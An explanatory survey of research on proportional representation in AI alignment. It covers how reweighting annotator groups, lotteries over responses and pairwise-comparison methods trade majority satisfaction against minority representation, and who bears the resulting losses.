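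Suppose an algorithm chooses ten answers to represent 100 people. Each person starts with an imaginary budget of one unit, and an answer costs ten units. The algorithm starts with a very high reward threshold and gradually lowers it. A person supports an answer once its reward to them reaches the threshold. As soon as an answer's supporters have ten units left between them, the algorithm adds it to the selection and takes ten units from their budgets. A group of 40 people with similar tastes can therefore pay for four answers.

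Kraiczy and colleagues proved that this procedure meets a version of proportionality that accounts for how much people like each answer. If 40 of the 100 people all give the same unselected answer a reward of at least 0.8, then at least four selected answers must each get a reward of at least 0.8 from someone in that group, though not necessarily the same person each time. In tests on political questions and personal advice, their routing method met the requirement more often than random selection or a standard clustering method did. The tests measured representation of simulated people, so errors in the simulations could still leave real groups out.

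A majority loses only a little under proportional representation. If it makes up 60% of the population, it gets about six of the ten answers instead of all ten, and its members can still read the answers they prefer. But the system then has a language model combine the selected answers into one response, and the researchers leave that step to future work. A summary that gave nine sentences to the majority's view and one to everyone else's would undo the proportional selection.

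The seats can also be reward functions in an ensemble. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask whether k rankings of the possible responses can stand in for the rankings of n people. One natural standard is proportionality on every pair of responses. With five rankings, for example, if at least 40% of people prefer one response to another, at least two of the rankings should place it higher. The researchers proved that this is sometimes impossible unless there are nearly as many rankings as people, in which case some group gets less than its proportional share of the rankings on at least one pair. Pairwise calibration avoids the problem by allowing small errors.

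Two other standards are always achievable. One requires that a response many people rank highly appear equally high in a proportional number of the k rankings. The other protects groups that share a set of favourites. If 40% of people have the same three responses at the top, in any order, two of the five rankings must put those three at the top. The pairwise standard is achievable if opinions lie along a single line and each person prefers responses closer to their own position. A political dispute between left and right might come close to that, but a dispute that mixes religion, class and region probably wouldn't.

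### Drawing answers in proportion

When users receive only one response, the developer can choose each candidate response with probability proportional to its support. The simplest method is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives the user that person's favourite response.

Suppose 60% of people want response A and 40% want B. Always giving A satisfies 60% of people. Drawing in proportion produces A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so the average share of people satisfied is

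$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52.$$

Each majority member's chance of getting their preferred answer falls from 1 to 0.6, and each minority member's chance rises from 0 to 0.4.

For a majority with share s, the average loss is

$$s - \big(s^2 + (1-s)^2\big) = (1-s)(2s-1).$$

If the majority's share of the population is s, each majority member's chance of getting their preferred answer falls by 1 − s, and each minority member's chance rises by the same amount. The majority outnumbers the minority by 2s − 1 of the population, so the net loss is (1 − s)(2s − 1). This loss peaks at 12.5 percentage points when the majority's share is 75%. It is small when the groups are nearly equal, because the gains almost cancel the losses, and when the minority is tiny, because its answer rarely comes up.

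| Majority share | Change in each person's chance | Satisfied if A is certain | Satisfied if drawn in proportion | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49 points | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| 60% | 40 points | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| 75% | 25 points | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 90% | 10 points | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| 99% | 1 point | 99% | 98% | 1 point |

At a 51–49 split, average satisfaction barely changes, but each member of the majority loses nearly half of their chance of being satisfied.

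The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. With a 60–40 split, drawing answers in proportion raises average welfare if each minority member has more than 1.5 times as much at stake as each majority member, but always giving the minority's answer would raise it more. A lottery would never beat choosing the better answer outright if the developer knew the stakes, so it is more like a hedge for a developer who doesn't.

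Random dictatorship, a lottery between the groups' favourites, can leave both groups worse off than a compromise would. Suppose everyone values the compromise at 0.8, on a scale where their own group's favourite is worth 1 and the other group's is worth 0. With a 60/40 split, random dictatorship gives majority members 0.6 on average and minority members 0.4, while always choosing the compromise would give everyone 0.8. Random dictatorship never chooses the compromise because it is nobody's first choice.

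Yet filling seats by probability can sometimes guarantee every voter more representation, on average, than any fixed committee can. *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting* (Becker, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two seats in which one committee gives every voter exactly one approved member, and any other pair leaves somebody with none. But if five other candidates share the two seats equally, each serving 40% of the time, every voter has 1.2 approved representatives on average. The paper also proves that proportional approval voting sometimes picks a committee when a mixture of this kind would be better for some voters and worse for none. A language model answers many prompts, so it could deliver such a mixture over time, although some users would still go unrepresented on a particular day.

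### Taking turns over many prompts

Over many prompts, a developer can plan whose answer to give instead of holding a separate lottery for each prompt. If a 60% majority and a 40% minority disagree completely on ten prompts, the policy could follow the majority on six and the minority on four. Average satisfaction is 52%, the same as with the lotteries, but the minority is certain to get its answer on four prompts. With the lotteries, it would get none about 0.6% of the time.

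Planning helps more when a group is more united on some prompts than on others. In the earlier example with many prompts, the majority's support for its favourite response was spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and 10% of the minority's choices went to the same response. The table compares three policies that follow one group or the other on each prompt, again measuring satisfaction as agreement with a group's choices.

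| Policy | Majority agreement | Minority agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the majority | 75% | 10% |
| Follow the minority on a random 40% of prompts | 55% | 42% |
| Follow the minority on the 40% that divide the majority most | 67% | 42% |

Choosing the prompts well reduces the majority's loss from 20 points to 8 without making the minority worse off. Reweighting also switches the outcome on the most divisive prompts first. But if the majority is unanimous on every prompt, a minority with 40% of the weight gets its way on none. Proportional rules matter most in that situation, and the majority also loses the most from them there.

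Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, analysed how the cost changes with the number of decisions. The same n voters face a series of decisions, or rounds, and approve at least one option in each. If there are R rounds, at least as many as there are voters, the price of JR is at most

$$\frac{R}{R-n+2\sqrt{n}-1}.$$

With 100 voters, the bound is 5.3 for 100 rounds, 1.7 for 200 and 1.09 for 1,000, so satisfying JR causes almost no loss over a long enough period.

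The price of JR falls as the number of rounds grows because JR guarantees each voter only one satisfactory round, however long the series lasts. Over 1,000 prompts, the policy can meet that requirement in at most 100 rounds and give the majority everything it wants in the other 900. A minority of 40% could then be satisfied only once without violating JR. Under EJR, if the minority's members agree with one another on every prompt, at least one of them must be satisfied on 400. Teh proved that the price of EJR doesn't fall in the same way. Even when there are several times as many rounds as voters, the worst case still grows in proportion to √n.

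These results fit a system that serves the same people repeatedly, such as an assistant that drafts a town's weekly notices. They apply less well to a public chatbot, where people ask their own questions and may never see the answers given to others. A user who asks one question during the other group's turn gets an answer that is wrong for them. The proofs also assume that the developer knows all the rounds in advance.

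### Population-proportional alignment

Random dictatorship requires knowing each person's favourite response, but most preference data contain only pairwise comparisons. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies how close a policy can get to proportional probabilities using these comparisons without any record of who made them.

They define a group as everyone who ranks the same response first. Let w_i be the share of people whose favourite is response i, and let π(y_i) be the probability that the policy produces it. The policy satisfies population-proportional alignment at level α if

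$$\frac{\pi(y_i)}{w_i} \ge \alpha \qquad \text{for every response } i \text{ that is somebody's favourite}.$$

When the level of proportional representation, α, is 1, every group's favourite appears exactly in proportion to the group's size. If 40% of people have the same favourite and the policy produces it 30% of the time, α can be no higher than 0.75. Ordinary RLHF without a penalty for diverging from the starting model can't guarantee any α above zero, and neither can Nash learning, because either may never produce a group's favourite.

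This standard conflicts with majority rule. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. In the 60–40 example it is A, so a method that always chooses the Condorcet winner always produces A, and the other 40% get a level of zero. No method can satisfy both requirements, however good its data, so a developer who wants some proportionality has to accept that a majority will sometimes not get the response it prefers.

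A further difficulty, which also affects ensembles, is that pairwise comparisons don't reveal people's favourites. Kim and colleagues compare two populations that rank three responses, a, b and c:

- In the first, a third of people rank them a, b, c, another third b, a, c, and the rest c, a, b.
- In the second, two thirds rank them a, b, c, and one third c, b, a.

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer a to c, and two thirds prefer b to c. The comparison data are identical, but exact proportionality requires probabilities of 1/3 each for a, b and c in the first population, and 2/3 for a, 0 for b and 1/3 for c in the second.

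Comparisons do limit how large each group can be. Someone whose favourite is response i chooses it in every comparison, so the group can't be larger than the response's lowest level of support against any alternative. The researchers call this limit u:

$$u_i = \min_{j\neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j).$$

Their policy then makes each response's probability proportional to its limit:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

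For both populations above, the limits are 2/3 for a and 1/3 each for b and c. They add up to 4/3, so the policy produces a 50% of the time and b and c 25% each. In the second population, the two thirds who favour a get it 50% of the time instead of 67%, and the one third who favour c get it 25% of the time instead of 33%. Both groups lose because the policy also gives a 25% chance to b, which everyone there ranks second. That may make b a tolerable compromise, but the policy produces it only because the data can't rule out a group that favours it. This loss would disappear if the developer asked people for their favourites.

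The level of proportionality is always at least 1 divided by the sum of the limits, which is 0.75 in this example. Developers can calculate this minimum from the comparisons alone. With two possible responses, the limits add up to 1, so the policy is exactly proportional. With many responses, the guarantee can become weak. Kim and colleagues proved that no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee a level above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of responses. If every pair splits evenly, the comparisons provide no basis for favouring any response, but half the population may still share a favourite that the other half ranks last. With 20 responses, a policy that produces each one equally often would produce that favourite only 5% of the time.

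### Limits on manipulation

A group may also try to gain influence by misreporting its preferences. Ordinary training can reward this because it ranks responses by Borda score. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30% of people rank three responses a, b, c, another 45% rank them b, a, c, and the remaining 25% rank them c, a, b. Response a has the highest Borda score. If the 45% falsely rank a last, b scores highest instead, and they get their favourite every time despite not being a majority.

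Under the proportional policy, the limits under honest reporting are 0.55 for a, 0.45 for b and 0.25 for c, so b appears 36% of the time. The same false reports lower a's limit to 0.30, which raises b's probability to 45% and reduces a's from 44% to 30%. The group gains nine percentage points at a's expense, but both responses now appear exactly as often as the number of their supporters warrants.

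In general, if a group with share w manipulates its reports, the probability of its favourite is at most

$$\frac{u}{u+1-w} \le \frac{1+w}{2},$$

where u is the limit for that response. The looser bound on the right would still allow a 45% group up to 72.5%, so it isn't very reassuring by itself. The tighter bound gives 45% in this example. It also implies that a group with less than half the population can't push its favourite above 50% if the response's limit is below one half. The guarantee covers one group acting alone and counts only the probability of its favourite. It doesn't stop a group from misreporting, but it limits how much everyone else can lose when one does.

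### Proportionality against win rate

Kim and colleagues also propose a setting, β, that moves the policy gradually from proportionality to majority rule:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i\,e^{\beta u_i}}{\sum_j u_j\,e^{\beta u_j}}.$$

With a 60–40 split, the policy gives the majority's answer 60% of the time when β is 0, 80% when it is 5 and 92% when it is 10. As β approaches infinity, the policy always chooses the response with the highest limit, which is the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

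A test on film recommendations used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset, with 100,000 pairwise comparisons sampled in each of 50 runs. The win rate is the probability that a random person prefers the recommended film to one drawn at random. As β increased, the win rate rose from 0.5987 to 0.7784, while the level of proportionality fell from 0.4869 to 0. Ordinary RLHF also had a win rate of 0.7784, and Nash learning had one of 0.7712, both with a proportionality level of 0.

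The most proportional policy did only about ten points better than recommending films at random. This is partly because most people's favourites differ when there are 20 films, and a film that one person loves may be no better than average for everyone else. Even under this policy, the worst-treated group's favourite appeared only about half as often as the group's share of the population warranted. The win rate fell by 18 points in all, but this average over everyone doesn't show how much fans of the most popular film lost or fans of the others gained.

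Groups gained less from manipulation under the proportional method. On average, a group could use it to raise its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under the proportional method with β set to 1.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on simulated preferences. In one test, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours. In two others, GPT-4.1 wrote and compared responses for an 80% majority and a 20% minority. The two groups differed in expertise (primary school pupils and PhD students) in one of these tests, and in whether they liked a friendly style in the other. The win rate here compares the trained model with the original.

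| Test | Win rate, β = 0 | Win rate, DPO | Proportionality, β = 0 | Proportionality, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.088 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.143 | 0.132 |
| Style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.501 | 0.379 |

On colours, the proportional policy lost 24 points of win rate, yet the worst-treated group's favourite colour still had less than a tenth of its fair probability. On expertise and style, the policy lost less than a point of win rate but gained little proportionality. If the minority was the worse-treated group on style, its preferred style appeared in about 10% of responses instead of 7.6%, still short of its 20% share.

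In theory, exact proportionality is possible with two options, so missing information can't explain the shortfall on expertise and style. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker trade-off largely to noise from the model that classified the responses. Training may also have failed to reach the intended probabilities. The experiments show that the setting can shift the balance on a small, well-defined set of answers, but not yet that a developer can obtain a chosen level of proportionality in ordinary conversation.

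### Taste, facts and safety

Drawing answers at random seems reasonable for a poem, a recipe or a film, because a user who dislikes the result loses little and can ask again. It is most useful when the system doesn't know the user's taste and can show only one response.

The same method would be harmful for questions of fact. If 5% of annotators prefer an answer with the wrong dose of a medicine, a proportional policy gives the wrong dose to 50,000 of every million people who ask. Those users include people from every group, and even the 5% don't benefit, since they presumably want the correct dose and are mistaken about what it is. Majority rule can do worse. If 60% of annotators prefer the wrong answer, majority rule gives everyone the wrong dose, while a proportional policy gives the correct one 40% of the time. Both methods treat annotators' preferences as goals to satisfy, but on questions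 of fact those preferences are only evidence about what is true.

Proportional representation also creates a safety problem because users can repeat a request. Suppose 2% of annotators prefer that the model help with a dangerous task, and the model helps 2% of the time. Someone who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting help at least once. The people harmed may never have used the system, so their losses wouldn't appear in measures of user satisfaction.

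Voting theory has a version of the same problem. *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* (2026) considers options that differ in quality as well as popularity. In its worst case for ten seats, nine go to poor options under justified representation (JR). If those are a tenth as good as the best options, the committee provides only 19% of the possible welfare. The loss could never be nearly that large if all options were equally good. The paper also analyses a version of JR that takes quality into account and has a better guarantee when every option meets a minimum quality.

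A developer could apply the same idea by excluding false and dangerous responses and then drawing in proportion from the rest. Excluding them is fairly uncontroversial for questions about medicine doses. For a question about abortion or the origins of a war, people disagree about which answers are false, and whoever sets the filter can remove a group's preferred answer before the draw. Showing several answers together is usually better for such questions, because a user who receives one answer at random can't tell that a different draw would have given the opposite one.

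## Losses outside the majority

When a developer gives one group more weight, everyone else's share shrinks, and the majority doesn't always lose the most. Suppose 80% of annotators form a majority, while two minorities, G and H, supply 10% each. On one prompt, 55% of the majority, 10% of G and 95% of H prefer response A to response B. Pooled support for A is 54.5%, so A ranks first. If the developer counts each of G's comparisons three times, support for A falls to 47.1% and B ranks first. Agreement with the ranking falls from 55% to 45% in the majority and from 95% to 5% in H, so the average loss for a member of H is nine times that for a member of the majority.

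Giving more weight to an underrepresented group can also harm members of that group who disagree with most of it, and users who resemble none of the annotators.

### Groups that get no extra weight

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how everyone else is affected when a developer favours one group while collecting labels. Because human labels are expensive, a developer may have a language model guess each person's preferences from a written profile and pay for real answers to only some comparisons. The guesses are more accurate for some people than for others, and with a fixed budget, buying more labels for one person leaves fewer for the rest.

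The researchers score the quality of the labels for person i as one minus their average squared error:

$$U_i = 1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\,\text{not bought}}\big(\hat p_{ij}-Y_{ij}\big)^2.$$

Here M is the number of comparisons per person, p̂ is the guessed probability that the person prefers the first response, and Y is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Comparisons with a human label have no error. The method, welfare-aware preference acquisition, then buys the labels that it expects to raise this total the most:

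$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+0.5)^{\rho}}{\rho}.$$

Members of a designated group get a weight w that is γ times everyone else's. When ρ is 1, the total is a weighted average of label quality. Lower values of ρ make improvements count more for people whose labels are still poor.

The main tests used four collections of 67 to 77 simulated people, with a randomly chosen tenth as the designated group and a budget that covered 20% of the comparisons. With ρ at 1, doubling the group's weight raised its label quality by 9.01 to 10.06 percentage points. The group received more than a third of the budget, and label quality fell for both the average person and the worst-served tenth. The table shows changes from equal weights with ρ at 1. The losses in its first row are ranges implied by the other results.

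| Setting | Designated tenth | Average | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double weight, ρ = 1 | +9.0 to +10.1 | −0.5 to −0.8 | −1.1 to −2.1 |
| Double weight, ρ = −5 | +3.7 to +4.1 | −0.1 to −0.2 | −0.6 to +0.1 |

The average includes the designated group's gain. Compared with an equal-weight budget, people outside the group lost about 1.5 to 1.9 points under the first setting and 0.5 to 0.6 under the second. Their labels were still much better than if the developer had bought none.

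Lowering ρ reduces the loss because the designated group's advantage then shrinks as its labels improve. A small gain for person i has value proportional to w(U + 0.5)^(ρ−1). When ρ is 1, a gain for a designated person always counts twice as much as the same gain for an outsider. When ρ is −5, this is true only while their labels are equally good. If the outsider's quality is 80%, the ratio falls to 1.28 when the designated person reaches 90%, and to about 1 at 96%. Above that, it is better to buy labels from the outsider.

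Giving more weight to the people with the poorest labels can still leave the worst-served people worse off. With ρ at −5, Ding and colleagues gave double weight to the tenth of people with the lowest estimated quality at the start, and that group gained 3.3 to 3.8 points. But other people took their place at the bottom, and the worst-served tenth at the end had labels 0.2 to 0.6 points poorer than under equal weights.

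The results were better on real survey answers from 3,130 Americans. With double weight and ρ at −5, the designated tenth gained 8.0 to 10.1 points and the worst-served tenth gained 0.9 to 3.3, while the average fell by about half a point. The quality of the guesses varied much more from person to person in these data, so there was probably more for the low value of ρ to correct.

Poorer labels harm people only if the trained policy serves them worse. Ding and colleagues trained policies with DPO on two of the simulated collections, using four combinations of γ and ρ, and tested how well each policy predicted the same people's choices on new comparisons. Results differed by at most 0.13 points across the four settings for the average, the worst-served tenth and the designated group. With ρ at 1, doubling the designated group's weight lowered that group's result by 0.10 points in both collections.

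In the end, people outside the favoured group lost almost nothing, but the favoured group also gained almost nothing. Measuring only label quality would have greatly overstated both effects. There was little to gain, since replacing every guess with a true label raised the average by only 1.4 to 1.7 points. The policy also learns about each person from other people's labels, and it reads a description of the user, so it can give different people different answers. A single reward model that ignores who is asking would put the groups in more direct conflict. The designated groups had only seven members each, and differences as small as 0.13 points could be due to chance in training. Choosing which comparisons to label mattered more than choosing whom to favour, since the method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points in the same tests.

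Ding and colleagues also proved a result that could help groups left without extra weight. Suppose a developer sets a minimum average label quality for every group, and the budget is large enough to meet all the minimums at once. Some set of group weights then supports an allocation that meets every minimum and has the highest average quality possible under them. Each group may need a separate weight, so raising one favoured group's weight is not always enough.

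### A fairness formula that costs a minority

Reweighting can even harm a minority whose treatment it is supposed to make fairer. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied this in ordinary classifiers, such as systems that predict which patients have an illness. They tested a widely used formula that gives each training example the weight

$$w(g,c)=\frac{P(g)\,P(c)}{P(g,c)}=\frac{P(c)}{P(c\mid g)},$$

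where g is the person's group and c is the outcome. Suppose 13.5% of a minority have the illness, compared with 10% of the majority. If the minority makes up 20% of the population, the overall rate is 10.7%. A minority patient with the illness gets a weight of 0.107/0.135, or 0.79, and a majority patient with it gets 1.07. In the weighted data, the illness is equally common in both groups.

The researchers applied the formula to 3,000 simulated datasets with these rates. The share of the minority's true cases that the classifier missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Before reweighting, the classifier had missed a larger share of the majority's cases, and the gap between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. About three quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority, a form of levelling down. Overall accuracy changed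 by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would see an improvement and not notice the harm to the minority.

Small groups lose the most because the formula pulls each group's predicted risk towards the overall rate, which the larger group dominates. In a logistic regression with enough data, the higher-risk group's predicted log-odds fall by 0.26 when it is the minority and by 0.07 when it is the majority. A minority patient's predicted risk of 55% drops to about 48%, below the 50% threshold for flagging a case. Missed cases rose by 6.1 points for a higher-risk minority and 2.0 for a higher-risk majority. The minority's rise ranged from 3.9 to 6.2 points across six types of classifier.

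When the minority had the lower rate of illness, the same formula cut its missed cases by 11.2 points. Ionescu and colleagues also point out that the simulated records were correct. If doctors screen a minority less often, its recorded rate of illness will be too low, and raising its predicted risk may correct the error.

The experiment is only an analogy for preference data. A comparison between two responses has no fixed outcome like "ill" or "healthy" that could be more common in one group, because swapping the order of the responses swaps the label. The formula also keeps each group's total weight the same and only moves weight between members with different outcomes, whereas a developer who reweights preference data usually gives a whole group more weight. Finally, a missed illness is an error no matter who judges it, but ranking response B above response A is wrong only for people who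 prefer A.

The parallel is closer when annotators label single responses as toxic or harmless. If women label more responses toxic than men do, the formula would give less weight to women's "toxic" labels and more to men's, until both groups appeared equally sensitive. A developer who recruited more women to learn what they object to would discard some of that information.

### Dissenters inside the chosen group

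In the survey of 1,095 people by Ali and colleagues, members of the same group often disagreed about toxicity. The measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}.$$

On toxicity, alpha was 0.33 for conservatives, 0.35 for White participants, 0.38 for both women and men, 0.39 for liberals and 0.44 for Black participants. An alpha of 0.38 means that women disagreed with one another 62% as much as they would have if their ratings had been shuffled at random. Carelessness probably explains some of this disagreement. The estimates are rough because each response had an average of 3.1 raters, often with only one or two from a given group.

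Giving a divided group more weight amplifies its internal majority. Suppose the group makes up 10% of annotators, and 70% of its members prefer response A to B, while only 45% of everyone else does. Pooled support for A is 47.5%, so B ranks first. If the developer raises the group's weight to 30%, support for A rises to 52.5% and A ranks first. The group's agreement with the ranking rises from 30% to 70%, so the change looks like a success. But the 30% of members who prefer B are worse off, because their preferred response ranked first before the change. Their share of the total weight rises from 3% to 9%, but the share of members who prefer A rises from 7% to 21%.

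If the group were split evenly, no amount of extra weight would put A first, because pooled support for A could only approach 50%. Low agreement within a group therefore limits both how much reweighting can help the group and how much it can harm the group's dissenters.

Members of a targeted group can disagree about things they care about deeply, such as reclaimed slurs, which some members use as terms of solidarity. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 people judge posts containing slurs aimed at communities they belonged to, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. The questions included whether they would report each post as hate speech. Agreement (alpha) was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against LGBTQIA+ people and 0.06 for the one against Black people. Agreement on whether to report a post rose only from 0.15 to 0.18 when participants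 assumed that its author belonged to the community. In interviews, participants linked their judgments to personal history and experience.

The sample is small, and Chance and colleagues did not try to make it representative. But they recruited through networks for AI researchers, so the participants were probably more alike than members of these communities in general. If a moderation system gave Black annotators extra weight, its decisions would tend to follow whichever view was more common among those who happened to be recruited. Some Black users might then lose posts they consider ordinary speech, or see posts they consider hateful stay up.

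*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what individuals think from their group's average. A developer can avoid it by grouping annotators by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Dissenters would then share a group with outsiders who agree with them. But the developer could no longer promise extra weight to groups such as women or a religious minority, only to people with a certain pattern of preferences.

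The table breaks down the differences between the models that Ali and colleagues trained on contrasting groups' ratings, averaged over seven base models.

| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female instead of male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

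The effects did not appear in every comparison. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness. The second row may seem surprising, because Black participants had rated responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did. One possible explanation is that higher ratings leave less for training to correct.

But an automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models, rather than members of either group. Its scores agreed with human experts' judgments 85% of the time. Automated judges can favour some groups' standards over others'. Occhipinti and colleagues found that language models given no demographic information matched White and college-educated annotators best. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, instruction-tuned models matched White annotators better than Black annotators by an average of 0.047. Those were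 different models rating politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, but a similar bias in GPT-4o-mini could explain part of the second row. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of group changes the model, but not whether the group's members, including the dissenters among them, liked the result.

In another test, Ali and colleagues compared ways of handling disagreement between raters before training. Keeping every rating cut toxicity, as measured by the judge, by 0.242, while replacing the ratings of each response with the majority's verdict cut it by 0.158. Part of the difference may come from having more training examples. But averaging the ratings, which also leaves one label per response, cut toxicity by 0.229. Majority verdicts also discard dissenters' ratings before any weighting takes place.

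### Users whom no annotator represents

Some groups of users have very few members among the annotators. Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany through Prolific and aimed for a balanced sample. Only 46 were over 60, although that age group makes up more than a fifth of the population in both countries. There were 28 Hispanic participants, 18 who used the pronouns "they/them" and six American Indians or Alaska Natives.

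Weighting could raise the over-60s' share only for the responses they had rated, and it would reduce the effective sample size. Each participant rated five of the roughly 1,760 responses, so the 46 people over 60 rated at most 13% of them, and the six American Indian and Alaska Native participants at most 2%. Weighting can't add a group's views on responses that nobody in the group rated, so a group can be included in the study and still have no influence on most of what the model learns.

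When another group is given more weight, the effect on unrepresented users depends on whose preferences they share. In the example at the start of this section, unrepresented users who shared H's preferences would lose as much as H did. A developer who measured satisfaction by group would detect H's loss but not theirs, because the test data, like the training data, would contain none of their choices.

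People who contributed no labels can also benefit from what the model learns about others. Ding and colleagues tested their policies on simulated people of this kind. With double weight for the designated group and ρ at −5, human labels for 20% of the training comparisons gave them 75% to 83% of the average improvement expected from a complete set. But these simulated people came from the same collections as the people in the training data, and the policy read a description of each one. A real group may be missing from the data because its members live differently, speak another language or don't use crowdwork platforms, so what the model has learned from others may not apply to them.

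Simulated annotators are a poor substitute for missing human annotators, because those that Occhipinti and colleagues tested tended to misstate minority views. Combining two traits in the prompt made the errors worse for ratings of offensiveness, and larger models had the same problem. The researchers compared 11 models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and identified this training as a possible cause.

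Simulating annotators with a language model can also remove disagreement within a group. In one example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four women rated the offensiveness of an angry comment about laws restricting women's bodies. Two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". A 70-billion-parameter Llama model prompted to answer as a woman put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on "very offensive". This is a single comment with four raters, but a developer who replaced the women with the model would have lost the strongest objection.

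The method that Ding and colleagues propose sends human labels where it expects the guesses to be worst, which could help people whom models misjudge. But it has to estimate the errors before seeing any real answers, so it uses three other language models as a reference. If p is the original model's guess and q is the average guess of the reference models, the expected squared error is

$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

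Suppose all the models are 95% sure that a person prefers response A, but similar people choose it only 10% of the time. The formula gives an expected error of about 0.05, but the true figure is about 0.81. The method would then spend its budget on other people, and the wrong guesses would be used in training as that person's preferences.

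## Who should bear the loss

Whether a group has a fair complaint depends on more than the size of its loss. A majority that had too much influence because a crowdwork platform recruited too many of its members has a weaker complaint than one whose influence falls below its share of the population. The strength of a complaint also depends on what the developer wanted from the annotators.

### What annotators contribute

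*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the evidence role, they give designers information about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. In the authority role, they decide how the system should behave, and their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not they know more than the designers.

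OpenAI's InstructGPT is an example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they treated agreement below 75% with their own labels as a reason to reject annotators. In this role, a group deserves extra weight only if its members reproduce the designers' judgments more accurately. Annotators have no complaint when the designers overrule them, because nobody offered them a say. Users can still object to the result, but they would be objecting to the designers' values.

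When ratings are evidence about a fact, annotators should be weighted by their reliability. When ratings are evidence about a community's preferences, each group's weight should match its share of the community, because counting a 10% group as 30% would misrepresent what people want. In both cases, a majority can fairly complain if the weights lead to a wrong answer, but not merely because it has lost influence.

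Annotators' influence matters in its own right only when they serve in the authority role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* compares such annotators to a small legislature. They need to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer probably also has to consent to their authority. Most annotator pools aren't random or representative samples, so a majority of the people who signed up can't claim a right to prevail. A majority of the population has a stronger claim, and a developer should give that majority a reason for reducing its influence.

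### Correcting a sampling error

The least controversial argument for extra weight assumes that the reward model should reflect a particular population's preferences, that a group makes up a smaller share of the annotators than of that population, and that the group's annotators choose roughly as its absent members would. If all three assumptions hold, raising the group's weight to its population share brings the model closer to those preferences. The majority loses only influence that it held by accident, so its complaint is weak.

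The strongest objection is that the last premise may be false, because paid annotators can be unrepresentative of their own group. A developer could check by giving the same prompts to a random sample of the group, though that costs money and may be hard for the groups with the fewest annotators.

Reweighting toward a target population also requires choosing that population. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from everyone the system will affect, including small children, who may need others to speak for them. A company might count only its customers. The same group can be underrepresented among annotators relative to one of these populations and overrepresented relative to the other.

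### Equal influence for each person

A second argument starts from the premise that everyone affected by a shared model has an equal claim to shape it. If a group's weight in training determines how much its members shape the model, each group's weight should equal its share of the population. By this argument, an underrepresented group that makes up 10% of the population should have its weight raised to 10%, but no higher. At 30%, each member would have nearly four times as much influence as anyone outside the group.

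Voting theory has a similar requirement, called anonymity, that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. This rules out giving some voters more weight than others. Applied to annotators, it would also rule out corrections for a skewed sample, which give an annotator triple weight if they represent three times as many people as other annotators do. These corrections weight annotators unequally so that each person in the population counts equally. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether anonymity should apply to AI, since some evaluators have more experience and others may have been influenced by their colleagues.

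The main objection to equal influence is that it ignores how much people have at stake. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) accept equal votes in general elections, where stakes are roughly equal. But they argue that when stakes are very unequal, equal power is disrespectful to the people with the most to lose, because others who barely care about the outcome can overrule them.

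### More say for the people most affected

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give people power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. This supports reweighting only if influence over a decision should rise with its effect on a person's interests, the decision affects one group much more than others, and the developer can estimate how much more.

They defend the first premise partly with a theorem. Suppose everyone votes for the option that serves their interests, and each vote is weighted by how much that person stands to gain or lose. Then the winning option is the one whose supporters gain more in total than its opponents lose. The theorem also allows gains for worse-off people to count for more.

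Weighting annotators by what they have at stake would restore the information about strength of preference that pairwise comparisons leave out. But stakes depend on the two options, so the weights have to vary between comparisons. A religious minority may have a lot at stake in jokes about its prayers but nothing special in a recipe. The argument therefore doesn't justify giving the group the same higher weight on every prompt.

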